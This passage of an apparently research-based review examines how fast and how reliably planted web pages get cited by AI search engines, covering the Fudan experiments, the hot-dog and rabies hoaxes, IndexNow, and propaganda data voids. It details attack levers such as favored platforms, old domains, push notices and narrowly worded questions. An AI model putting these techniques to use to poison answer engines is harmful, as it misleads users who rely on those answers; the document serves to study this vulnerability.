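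The day given for each topic is when the quickest of ten engines cited it, so this result isn't directly comparable with the first experiment's, though it sounds faster. By the same measure, the Cactus Gravity Protocol took one day, even though Yuanbao apparently took seven. The researchers also chose the three platforms that had worked best in the first experiment, which favored quick success.

The standard for success was also lenient, since a topic succeeded if any one of its 210 answers cited a planted post or contained a marker. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of doing so, a topic would succeed 88% of the time. The cite rate is more informative. Over the full week, 680 of 2,100 answers (32.4%) cited a planted post and 604 (28.8%) contained a marker. That cite rate is close to the 37% for the Cactus Gravity Protocol over its full first week, although each new topic had three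 posts instead of nine.

Results differed widely between topics. An invented photography project was cited in 58.1% of answers and by eight engines, while a smart door latch was cited in 22.4% and by three. Across all ten topics, 49 of the 100 engine-topic pairs produced a citation within the week, none of them from DeepSeek.

The only topic that failed was a scented storage box. After reading the answers, the researchers concluded that the engines had probably misread or rewritten its name, so their searches never found the planted posts.

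Liu and colleagues drew their topics from two prepared sets. Every successful topic in one set was first cited on day 2, and every topic in the other was first cited on day 1. This split may reflect how or when the team posted each set, which would be a simpler explanation than a difference between topics such as bookstores and theme parks.

### Growth after the first citation

An engine can keep finding an attacker's articles after it first cites one. In a longer run with the original 27 articles, the team kept asking its daily questions and left the articles online through day 11. Doubao began citing the invented concept on day 1 and reached 34 citations on day 10. The team asked five questions a day, so each answer that day averaged nearly seven citations of planted pages, from a set of nine articles. A reader who checked the sources would have seen several publications that appeared to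 agree.

Qwen never cited the articles on the Cactus Gravity Protocol during the run, but it cited those on the other two topics on day 1. It could evidently find new pages within a day, so generally slow crawling cannot explain the missing citations. Either Qwen had not indexed the Cactus Gravity Protocol articles or its search did not select them.

The researchers deleted the articles after measuring on day 11, and some engines kept citing them. The growth figures therefore stop at day 11, and the counts might have kept rising if the pages had stayed up.

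### Favored and unfavored publishing platforms

All of these articles appeared on sites that the engines already cited often. To find out how much this mattered, Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations. The two articles in a pair had the same structure, length and timing but made conflicting claims, each with its own markers. The researchers published one on a platform that the engines had cited often in March and the other on a platform that the engines had cited rarely or never.

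The article on the favored platform drew the first citation or marker in all five pairs. The team then added more posts on the unfavored platform and repeated the same questions to see how many posts it would take to get any response. The best of the unfavored platforms, which had received three citations in March, needed 20 posts. The worst was a self-hosted WordPress site, where 40 posts went uncited for a week.

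Liu and colleagues warn against turning their thresholds into a conversion rate, such as one post on the right platform being worth more than 40 on the wrong one. Each pair involved a different destination and a different combination of platforms. The extra posts also had to compete with the article on the favored platform, which the engines had already found. The researchers say they balanced the stances, but in their summaries of all five pairs, the more attractive claims about the destination appear on the favored platform. A preference for upbeat travel advice could therefore explain part of the result. The WordPress site was probably still a worse place to publish than the others, but how much worse is uncertain.

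In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern using a different design. They invented 56 claims on topics with little or no web coverage and published one page for each. They put 20 pages on a domain more than six years old, which other sites linked to and Google already indexed automatically. They put 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand, and 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to discover. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

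The planted page contributed to the answer, or at least appeared among its links, in 31% of cases overall and in 42.3% of cases on the old domain and the submitted sites. Those two groups held 41 of the 56 pages, and 42.3% × 41/56 comes to 31%, which implies that the other 15 pages, on new sites that nobody had submitted, had no successes. That fits the failure of the WordPress site, but it does not prove that such pages never work, because even with a true success rate of 18% per page, all 15 would fail about one time in twenty.

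Guerra and colleagues also report that Google crawled and indexed new pages on the old domain within two days. They attribute even that delay to limits on how many pages Google would process. This figure measures how long indexing took, not how soon AI answers cited the pages.

### One page on a personal site

Unlike these attempts, a much better known one succeeded. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported that he had published a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which did not get much traffic. The page ranked him first, based on a championship in South Dakota that never took place. He told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked about the subject.

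Futurism adds that the Gemini app and AI Overviews repeated the claim, but Claude did not. The chatbots sometimes remarked that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it was not satire, which seemed to stop the remarks.

The idea came from Lily Ray, a search engine optimization specialist who had run a similar test in January. Ray (2026) reports in *The AI Slop Loop* that she posted an AI-written article on her blog about a Google ranking update that had never happened. In the article, she claimed that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews presented the update as real, although her site was the only source for it. When she asked about the pizza, the answer connected the made-up detail to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story but added that it did not match Google's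 official announcements.

Ray founded Algorythmic, a consultancy that advises clients on visibility in search engines and AI answers, so she has a commercial interest in showing that such answers are easy to influence. Germain has no such business, but he acted on her tip and she describes his test as a follow-up to her own, so their results do not independently confirm each other.

Neither test shows how often engines repeat a planted claim, because Germain and Ray report that an engine repeated the claim within 24 hours but not how many times they asked or what share of the answers included it. The 24 hours is also only an upper limit on the wait, as is day 1 in the Fudan data, because the researchers asked once a day. In one case that they followed more closely, Doubao cited a commercial vendor's post within an hour.

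### Why Germain's page succeeded and the WordPress posts did not

The most likely explanation is the site's history. A site with few visitors may still have been online for years, with links from other sites and regular visits from crawlers. Ray suspected that her site's many inbound links and its reputation in her field had helped her. Germain's success shows that a site needs neither heavy traffic nor a reputation in search marketing, but a brand-new site might not do as well. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, the new sites that nobody submitted did not.

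No one has yet tested this explanation cleanly by publishing the same text on an old site and a new one at the same time. Guerra and colleagues came closest, but they gave each group of sites different topics, and their old site differed from the new ones in its links and hosting as well as its age. The WordPress posts and Germain's page differed in almost every way. For example, the posts described real places that other pages already covered, while Germain's hot dog ranking had no competing pages.

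The delay also varies by engine. Doubao first cited the Fudan team's invented concept on day 1 and Yuanbao on day 7, while DeepSeek never cited it or any of the ten later topics. Differences in how strongly engines favor recent pages may explain part of this. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), which analyzed 97,968 citation records, found that Doubao and DeepSeek responded most strongly to a page's recency and that Yuanbao cited the oldest pages. This fits the results for Doubao and Yuanbao, but not for DeepSeek. DeepSeek also relied less on its top twenty sites than any other engine did, so posts on a handful of platforms may have had less chance of being among its sources.

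Recency does not easily explain Claude's behavior either. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) found that the median page Claude cited was 5.1 months old, compared with 8.0 months for ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT repeated Germain's ranking and Claude did not. The median age does not show how soon an engine first cites a page, because a page first cited on its second day and then cited for two years will raise the median. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* suggested that Claude was either more discerning than the others or slower to pick up the page. Another possibility is that Brave, which supplies Claude with search results, had not indexed Germain's site or had ranked his page too low. The Fudan team did not test Claude, so Claude's usual delay is unknown.

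An engine's main language predicts how soon it cites a planted claim less well than one might expect. Seven of the nine platforms in the first Fudan experiment were Chinese, but three of the four engines used mainly in English apparently cited the invented concept on day 1, compared with one of the six Chinese engines. Language probably has more effect on whether a page can reach an engine at all. In the March survey, the Chinese engines rarely cited the major English-language sites, apart from technical ones such as GitHub, so an English blog post like Germain's might never appear in their answers.

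The wording of the question may matter as much as the site. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited only pages its own search had retrieved, so a planted page has to match the queries the engine derives from the question. The questions in these tests made a match easy because they named the invented thing or described it closely. Ray even asked about the pizza, a detail nobody could have known without reading her article. Guerra and colleagues found that adding more of the planted page's keywords to a question raised the success rate further. They assume that an attacker has already led people to search for the term, for instance by praising an invented supplement in a forum for parents.

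Without that kind of preparation, few people would ever see the planted answers. Gizmodo noted that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on Germain's topic. According to Ray, Google said in its defense to the BBC that "data voids" (questions on which the web holds few or no reliable pages) can lead to lower quality results, and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. The 24-hour figure therefore applies to a question that almost nobody asks, and doesn't show that a new page could change the answer to a popular question by the next day.

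### The tests that nobody reports

Published demonstrations probably make planting a claim look easier than it is, because people seldom report failed attempts. Suppose a page on an ordinary personal site has a 20% chance of appearing in an AI answer within a day, and ten people try it independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If only the successes reach the public, readers will hear about the few pages that worked within a day and not about the others. The 20% is made up, but any modest success rate would skew the public record in the same way. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a China Central Television demonstration in which two AI models ranked an invented fitness wristband highly within days, but the broadcaster would have had little reason to air a test that failed.

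One failed attempt became public because it was a response to a successful one. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article about a later contest in Paris, with herself in first place. When Germain or others asked, the chatbot still named him as champion. He thought this was mainly because more pages mentioned his claim by then, including several blog posts and his own BBC article, which said the claim was false. If he was right, exposing the hoax helped keep the false claim in the chatbot's answers.

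Germain also made up a ranking of traffic police officers by their skill with hula hoops. Pierre-Louis searched for it during their interview, and AI Overviews repeated it, including a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops. This makes it less likely that the hot dog page's success was a fluke, but both successes came from the same author and involved questions with no competing answers.

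This bias affects the systematic studies less because they report failures along with successes. Liu and colleagues published the results for DeepSeek, the storage box and the 40 WordPress posts, and Guerra and colleagues included the new sites in their overall rate. But Liu and colleagues caution that their exact rates come from a single campaign in March and April 2026 and may change as the engines do.

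## Does notifying search engines of a new page shorten the wait?

Notifying a search engine can bring its crawler to a new page sooner, but there seems to be no published controlled measurement of how much time this saves. In this practice, called push indexing, a site tells a search engine that a page is new, changed or deleted instead of waiting for a crawler to find out. Bing and several smaller engines accept these notices through a shared protocol, IndexNow. Google does not take part and offers its own, more restricted ways to notify it.

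### How IndexNow works

A site owner first has to prove control of the site. According to IndexNow's *Documentation*, the owner saves a key of 8 to 128 characters in a text file on the site, normally at its top level. When the owner submits an address with that key, the search engine fetches the file and checks that the keys match. A key file in a subfolder covers only the pages in that folder.

The owner, or more often the site's software, then sends a request listing up to 10,000 new, changed or deleted pages. The engine replies with a code. 200 confirms only that it received the addresses, 202 means it still has to check the key, and 429 means too many requests, with the note "potential Spam".

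The rules in IndexNow's *Documentation for search engines* require the receiving engine to pass the addresses on to the other participants within 10 seconds of verifying them. IndexNow's *FAQ* lists six companies and engines that take submissions: Amazon, Bing, Naver, Seznam.cz, Yandex and Yep. Google, which is not on the list, began testing the protocol in 2021, according to the website builder Wix, but has not announced whether it will adopt it.

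Each engine then decides whether to crawl the page, based on its crawl quota for the site, its schedule and its assessment of the site's quality. If it crawls the page, it decides separately whether to index it. Two engines can therefore treat the same notice differently. Submitted addresses count toward the site's crawl quota, so submitting many can leave fewer crawls for the site's other pages.

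The list of participants limits which answer engines a notice can influence. Google is not on it, which rules out AI Overviews. Also missing are Brave, Claude's search supplier, and the Chinese companies whose assistants the Fudan team tested. A notice seems most likely to help with Microsoft's Copilot and with ChatGPT, which relies partly on Bing.

Someone who posts on another company's platform usually cannot place a key file there, but the platform can send the notice. Microsoft Bing's *IndexNow*, a guide for site owners, recommends that video platforms report every upload and that forums report new posts and comments. To limit the number of notices, it suggests sending one for each of the first 20 comments, then for every fifth comment up to the 100th and every tenth up to the 1,000th. A false comment on a popular thread, the attack that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov simulated, might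 therefore prompt a new crawl without further action by the attacker.

### What Microsoft's 50% measures

Madhavan, a product manager at Bing, reported that 50% of the newly indexed addresses that users clicked in Bing's results came from IndexNow. He gave this figure in *IndexNow*, a July 2025 presentation to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. He added that Bing does not favor these pages in its rankings, although it does give weight to fresh content.

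This share does not measure time saved. Suppose 100 new pages receive clicks and Bing learned of 50 of them through IndexNow. The share is 50% whether Bing's crawler would otherwise have found those 50 pages a minute later or a week later.

It also covers only pages that people clicked, so it doesn't show how likely a submitted page is to succeed. It leaves out submitted pages that Bing never crawled, never indexed or ranked too low for anyone to notice.

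Earlier figures suggest the share depends heavily on how many sites use IndexNow (Microsoft Bing, *IndexNow adoption gains momentum*; Wix; Search Engine Roundtable, *New Bing Webmaster Tools IndexNow Insights & Top SEO Insights*, 2024).

| Date | Share credited to IndexNow | What the share is of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 7% | New addresses clicked in web search results | Microsoft Bing |
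| Undated | 12% | Clicked addresses that Bing had discovered in the previous 48 hours | Wix |
| March 2024 | 17% | All addresses clicked in Bing's results | Search Engine Roundtable |
| July 2025 | 50% | Clicked, newly indexed addresses | Madhavan |

The rows count different things, so the rise from 7% to 50% doesn't reliably measure growth. But adoption did grow over the same period, helped by plug-ins and hosting services that send the notices automatically. The number of submitted addresses doubled in the six months to March 2024. When a site's software sends a notice as soon as a page goes up, the notice will often arrive before the crawler does, even if the crawler visits the site every few minutes.

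### Submitted pages that stay out of Bing

Madhavan's slides promote "swift indexing", but his diagram places a crawl decision between the notice and the crawl. Microsoft Bing's *Take control of your SEO game with real-time indexing* says that using IndexNow does not guarantee that search engines will crawl or index a page, but that engines will "generally prioritize" submitted addresses over others they know about.

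The wait can be long even after a search engine is notified. Blue Digits (2026), in *Website not indexed on Bing even after implementing indexnow*, complained on a Microsoft help forum that Bing had not indexed a client's website after "well over 2 months", despite IndexNow and manual submissions. Google had indexed the site. Bing's inspection tool indicated that the page could be fetched and indexed, with two minor warnings, yet every submitted address remained "pending". An independent adviser replied that Bing still weighs a site's quality, duplication and links before it crawls. Nobody from Bing explained the delay. People post on help forums when something goes wrong, so this case doesn't show how common such waits are.

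### Tests without a comparison group

Website Spec's *IndexNow*, a reference page for web developers, says that Bing typically recrawls a page within minutes of being notified, compared with hours or days for a page listed only in a sitemap. It gives no measurements for these times.

Yesilyurt (2024), in *How to Submit & Index Your Page on SearchGPT?*, measured the wait on only two websites. He used IndexNow to submit a new page on a site that Bing already indexed. The page was about a meaningless phrase, "Rewarded OEM Playback SDK", so it would have no competition. Bing indexed the page in about two minutes, and ChatGPT's search function cited it after 48 hours. He also submitted a brand-new site, which was still missing from both Bing and ChatGPT's search function after 76 hours.

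Yesilyurt notified Bing about both sites, so the notice cannot explain why only one appeared. The established site's history is a more likely reason. He did not test a similar page without notifying Bing, so Bing might have found the successful page almost as quickly without his help. The 48-hour result is even harder to interpret because he had first pasted the page's address into ChatGPT and asked for its title. His server log recorded a visit from an OpenAI crawler, so OpenAI could have learned of the page from him rather than from Bing.

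For Google, the closest thing to a comparison is an experiment by Guerra and colleagues, in which the new sites they didn't submit apparently had no successes. The new sites they submitted by hand may have done better, but the researchers combined those results with the old domain's and weren't testing the effect of submission.

No published study appears to have properly tested whether notification shortens the wait, though the test would be simple. A researcher could publish pairs of similar pages on the same site, submit one page from each pair at random, and record when each crawler arrived and when each engine first cited each page. Repeating this on an old site, a new site and a publishing platform would show where notification helps.

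### Google's own routes

Site owners can tell Google about new pages by submitting a sitemap, a file listing a site's addresses, which Google recommends for large numbers of pages. Google says that crawling can take "anywhere from a few days to a few weeks" and that a request may not lead to inclusion in its results "instantly or even at all". Hosted services such as Blogger and WordPress usually submit new pages automatically.

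Google may leave most of a site unindexed even after receiving its sitemap. *Number game* (2017) reports that the operators of the Virtual Language Observatory, an online catalog of language resources, gave Google sitemaps listing about 881,000 records in February 2016. By October 10, Google had indexed 37,172 of them, or 4.2%, and the catalog's traffic had barely changed. The paper attributes part of the difficulty to Google's indexer being a "black box". The percentage does not carry over to a blog with one planted review, which is very different from a huge catalog of similar records.

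Only a site's verified owners and full users can manually ask Google to crawl an individual page, using the URL Inspection tool in Search Console. Google limits the number of requests, and asking again for the same page does not speed up the crawl. The limits are unlikely to rise soon. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Unlikely To Increase Request Indexing Quota In Search Console* (2023) quotes Google's John Mueller, who gave the reason as "how much junk we get submitted there".

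The third route, the Indexing API, lets a site's software notify Google directly. It is the most like IndexNow, but Google's *Using the Indexing API* restricts it to pages with job postings or livestreamed events, so a product review or news article does not qualify. A successful reply means only that Google "may try to recrawl this URL soon".

Google's *Requesting Approval and Quota* gives a default quota of 200 notices a day per project, including deletion notices. The service is free, but until recently anyone who needed more had to fill in an approval form. *Google's Indexing API Docs No Longer Explain How To Get Approval* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that Google had removed the form and the instructions but left the default quotas in place.

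Google says in its *Indexing API Quickstart* that a notice sent through the API prompts its crawler to visit sooner than an updated sitemap would, but it does not say how much sooner. In May 2025, Search Engine Roundtable quoted Mueller as saying that "a lot of spammers" misuse the API for content it does not support. He advised site owners to use it properly or not at all, but did not say whether Google penalizes misuse.

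### Which waits a notice can shorten

Notifying a search engine of a new page can cut the wait for discovery almost to zero and may shorten the wait for a crawl. It does not make the engine index the page, retrieve it for a particular question or cite it.

In the kettle example, suppose a notice removed the 6-hour wait for discovery and cut the 10-hour wait for a crawl to an hour. The page would be searchable after 21 hours instead of 36. A researcher who asked one question a day would still wait about 11 more days for the first citation, so the total wait would fall by 5%, from about 12.5 days to 11.9. With ten questions a day, it would fall by about a quarter, from 2.6 days to 2.0. A notice therefore helps most when engines readily cite the page once they have it.

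A notice could speed up discovery most for a new site that nobody links to, but it is also least likely to be enough for such a site. Yesilyurt's new site did not appear in Bing even though he had submitted it. Liu and colleagues do not report notifying any search engine about their uncited WordPress posts. A notice might have brought crawlers to those posts sooner, but the engines had shown no sign of favoring the site.

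Notifying search engines may not help an author who publishes on an open platform that crawlers visit constantly. The Fudan team's articles on such platforms were first cited within a day, again with no reported notification. Either the crawlers found the articles on their regular visits or the platforms sent their own notices.

ChatGPT does not seem to need a recent crawl by Bing before it opens a page. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, examined the server logs of their employer's website, Glasp, which has separate pages for many YouTube videos. Between October 27 and November 23, ChatGPT fetched tens of thousands of these pages in response to users. Of the pages it fetched, 57.8% had not been visited by either Bing's or Google's crawler in the previous 28 days.

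The pages may still have been in the two indexes, as Watanabe and Nakayashiki caution, because an index can keep a copy from an older crawl. OpenAI's own crawler may also have found some of the pages, and users may have pasted in links to others. The study covers one site and does not isolate new pages, so it does not show how long a new claim takes to appear in answers. It does suggest that an attacker who edits an older page might not have to wait for Bing to crawl it again, since a live fetch reads the current text.

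### Deletion notices and submission logs

When a deleted page's address returns an error code such as 404 or 410, the owner can also submit that address through IndexNow so that participating engines can drop the page. Google's Indexing API accepts similar notices for the page types it covers, though a successful reply again means only that Google "may" remove the page. A platform that takes down a planted post could use these notices to speed up its removal from search indexes, but answer engines might still cite the deleted page, as some did in the Fudan experiment.

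Participants in IndexNow must log each verified address with the time they received it, keep the log for at least a week and let the other participants download it. If someone submitted near-identical articles from 30 new domains within a few minutes, Bing, Yandex and the other participants could see the timing, but not who sent the addresses, because the shared log holds only times and addresses. IndexNow presents the logs as a backup for notices lost in transmission and does not mention using them against spam.

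Google can learn more about the sender because its Indexing API requires a registered account and proof of ownership for each site. Anyone who submits a network of supposedly independent sites through one account gives Google evidence that the same operator controls them all. Google also checks submissions for spam and can revoke access for abuse.

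## How much harder is it when other sources already answer the question?

Competing sources make a planted claim much less likely to reach an answer, but the amount of competition depends more on the exact question than on the general subject. The quickest successes came from questions about hot dog championships and invented protocols that only the planted page answered. One view is that we can learn little from such tests about real questions, because an engine that can find good sources will use them. Another is that an attacker can choose the question, and even a famous subject has questions that no existing source answers.

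### One campaign, three kinds of topic

The first experiment by Liu and colleagues allows a small direct comparison, because it used nine articles each on the existing debate about junior programmers, the invented concept and the invented keyboard.

| Topic | Engines that cited it | Cite rate after first citation | Marker appearance rate after first citation | Citing answers as a share of the 350 sought |
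|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | 37% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | 9% |
| Existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | 5% |

The two middle columns leave out much of the difference because they count only engines that cited the topic. Over the whole week, eight times as many answers cited the concept as cited the debate.

The three rates also come from different sets of engines. Only Wenxin cited all three topics, and its rate fell from 64% for the concept to 13% for each of the others, though that is only two answers out of 15. Doubao's rate fell from 86% for the concept to 26% for the keyboard, and Perplexity's from 37% for the concept to 11% for the debate. By contrast, Qwen never cited the concept but cited the keyboard in 57% of answers and the debate in 29%.

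Liu and colleagues decline to read the table as a measure of competition because "topic identity, competition, and query intent move together". The keyboard had no more history on the web than the concept, so a lack of existing pages cannot explain why the concept did better. However, the researchers asked what the concept was and how people used it, but for the keyboard they asked whether it suited a particular need, how it compared with alternatives and whether to buy it. Real keyboards compete for a place in the answers to those questions, even though nobody else has written about the invented one.

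The ten later topics fit this explanation. Three were manufactured products (a door latch, a toy and a storage box), and these had the three lowest cite rates. The engines cited the products in 15% of answers overall, against 40% for the other seven topics, which were mostly places. The researchers did not plan this comparison, and the storage box, whose name was misread, lowers the products' average. Even so, an invented product seems to face more competition than an invented place or event.

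Competition may affect both whether an answer cites a page and what it takes from it. At least 27 of the 31 answers that cited the keyboard articles contained none of their markers. For the concept, about one answer contained a marker for every two that cited a planted page.

The debate still gives some support to the view that the attacks also work on topics with established coverage, since three engines cited the planted articles despite all the existing pages. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect is not limited to topics with little competition, but add that commercial or political topics with more competition may require more posts, older accounts or more reader engagement, none of which they tested.

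### Data voids and Kremlin-linked sites

Research on Russian propaganda has produced the most developed argument that planted claims succeed mainly where good sources are missing. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, reported that chatbots had repeated falsehoods from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. NewsGuard saw this as a sign of "LLM grooming", which means deliberately planting false claims for language models to pick up.

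In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) proposed that chatbots cite Pravda when they can find nothing better. They also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all the prompts in its test, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

For their own test, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions on April 22, 2025. They ran each question in four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard. Three were about well-known claims that journalists had widely debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five used details that appeared only in Pravda's stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 bioweapons laboratories in Armenia.

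| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's questions | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Details found only in Pravda's stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, only four used it to support one. About two thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation. The rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a propaganda site more credit than it deserves. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a chatbot misleads someone in this way only when the question is very specific, the topic is poorly covered and the chatbot's safeguards fail.

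Pravda was absent from answers about well-known claims, but this finding is based on only three questions and, in effect, two chatbots, because ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda on any question. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda citations and Grok the other six.

Most of the false answers, 14 of the 21, came from Gemini, which supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers but never cited Pravda. *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025) explains that each chatbot determined whether to search the web, so some false answers may have come from training data or been made up. The researchers think invention is unlikely to be the main cause, since several chatbots supported the same false claims and none fabricated web addresses, but they do not rule it out. Data voids therefore explain Copilot's citations better than Gemini's errors.

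Critics object mainly to the contrast between data voids and manipulation. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes how propagandists spread a story through fringe outlets until it fills a void and AI systems repeat it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), written for the research organization Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. According to Riddle, a site about Russian politics, the two sets of findings don't contradict each other, because propaganda does well on obscure topics until they attract attention.

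Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target particular voids. They doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and a network targeting voids would be more selective. This is a reasonable argument about Pravda's intentions, but it matters less for whether an attack is feasible, since a page that fills a void by accident shows that someone could do the same deliberately.

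Larger studies mostly support the view that ordinary questions are safer. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, evaluated five models and found far less propaganda than earlier small studies had suggested. It was especially rare when the questions resembled ordinary searches for information about Ukraine. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) audited four assistants, which cited some 28,700 sources across all topics. It counted about 130 citations of disinformation sources on the Russia–Ukraine war, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

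*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that major AI platforms usually cite propaganda aligned with the interests of US adversaries when they answer questions about international conflicts, which are well-known topics. But an answer can cite propaganda without accepting it, as most of the answers that cited Pravda did.

A more worrying case fits the data-void account well. Euronews (2026) reported that Demos, a British think tank, tested AI models on 50 narratives from ten articles by an outlet under EU sanctions. Gemini and other models reportedly cited the outlet on several claims, including one that Ukraine used dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. Few reliable publications had probably written about a claim that grotesque before somebody asked a chatbot about it.

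### When a correction is available

In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported a test of false claims about current events, with ordinary search as a baseline. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. For each, they wrote one neutral question about whether the event had happened and one that assumed it had. For example, they wrote a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, although Russia had shelled it.

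NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. On average, they debunked the false narrative about three quarters of the time, and all six rejected the premise of the monastery question. To count as a debunking, an answer had to begin with an accurate reply or a challenge to the premise, correctly analyze the claim or its sources at some point, and reach the right conclusion. A misleading answer with a correct warning at the bottom did not count. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

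NPR counted only complete failures when it compared AI answers with search results. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search results, but the AI summaries above those results failed more often. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the narratives, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

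This standard favors search engines, because one good link on the first page is enough for them to pass, even if the user never clicks it. That makes the chatbots' better result more impressive and the summaries' worse result less damning. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing for fewer than half.

Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the supposed failures included useful context and links. If the questions were rare, an attack should have been relatively easy, yet the chatbots still rejected most of the falsehoods. Chatbots may also find corrections that a person would miss. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that he had seen one find the only existing rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

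The test had no comparison group of claims without corrections, so it cannot show how much the corrections helped. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has studied this more directly. According to NPR, his working paper found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

A correction on the web doesn't guarantee a correct answer, however. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. They concluded that the models need someone to select the relevant evidence for them, even with web search.

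Corrections also take time to appear. DW, the German broadcaster, warns that chatbots are more likely to fail on new, fast-spreading false reports, when the chatbots cannot yet find fact checks. Even a heavily covered subject can therefore lack sources that correct a false story in its first days.

### How Donald Trump died of rabies

Few people receive more news coverage than the US president. Yet in June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature displayed the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 after catching it from Vice President JD Vance, who had supposedly died of it too.

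OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, attributes the answer to a coordinated campaign by the Reddit group r/poisonAI. The group, which aims to feed false information to AI systems, started in January and had 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Its members spread the story in posts written like ordinary news. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* quotes one that gave the cause of death and the exact date.

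The story appeared on a site called WKNA49 News as well as on Reddit, and DuckDuckGo's answer cited the WKNA49 page. According to the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page, the answer also cited an unrelated ABC News report alongside it. To a reader who looked only at the source names, a national broadcaster would have appeared to confirm the story.

The wording of the question in the widely shared screenshot, "when did trump die of rabies", explains how the hoax could overcome so much competition. Thousands of pages described what Trump was doing that June, implying that he was alive, but hardly any would have contained both "Trump" and "died of rabies", so the planted pages matched the question best. A search for Trump's schedule that week would have retrieved quite different pages, and none of these reports indicates that the hoax appeared in answers to questions like that.

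This is the best real example of an attacker finding a question that no other source answers on a widely covered subject. It has the same limitation as Germain's hot dog ranking, because hardly anyone asks when Trump died of rabies without having already heard the story. The hoax involved one search engine, and nobody has reported how often people asked the question or how often the answer was wrong.

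### Search spam rarely gets through

An attacker who wants to influence the answer to a question that people already ask has to displace existing pages. Spammers have done this to ordinary search engines for decades. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the spammers' methods also work on AI search.

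They collected 1,000 real spam sites, each of which had reached Google's top 50 results for a particular query, and sent the same queries to nine AI search products three times each. The spam could fail at three stages. The product did not search in 15.7% of cases, the search did not return the spam site in 98.2% of the remaining cases, and the answer left the site out in 85.2% of the cases that got that far. The chance of passing all three is

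(1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.0022

or about two in a thousand, which is where the headline figure of 99.78% resistance comes from.

The test covered five techniques. Keyword stuffing, or filling a page with popular search terms, never worked. Link farms (groups of sites that link to one another) and redirects from hacked sites rarely worked. Cloaking, which shows crawlers a different page from the one people see, did slightly better. Pages that hid a promotion inside copied legitimate text got through most often. ChatGPT cited none of the spam, but the stage rates for Komo, a small AI search engine, imply that it cited about 4.5% of the pages with hidden promotions.

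These figures overstate how much resistance is due to defenses against spam. Chen, Hong and colleagues did not run the same test on honest pages for comparison. An honest page that ranks 40th on Google would also seldom appear in an answer with ten sources. The comparison by Grossman and colleagues showed that the lists differ even near the top.

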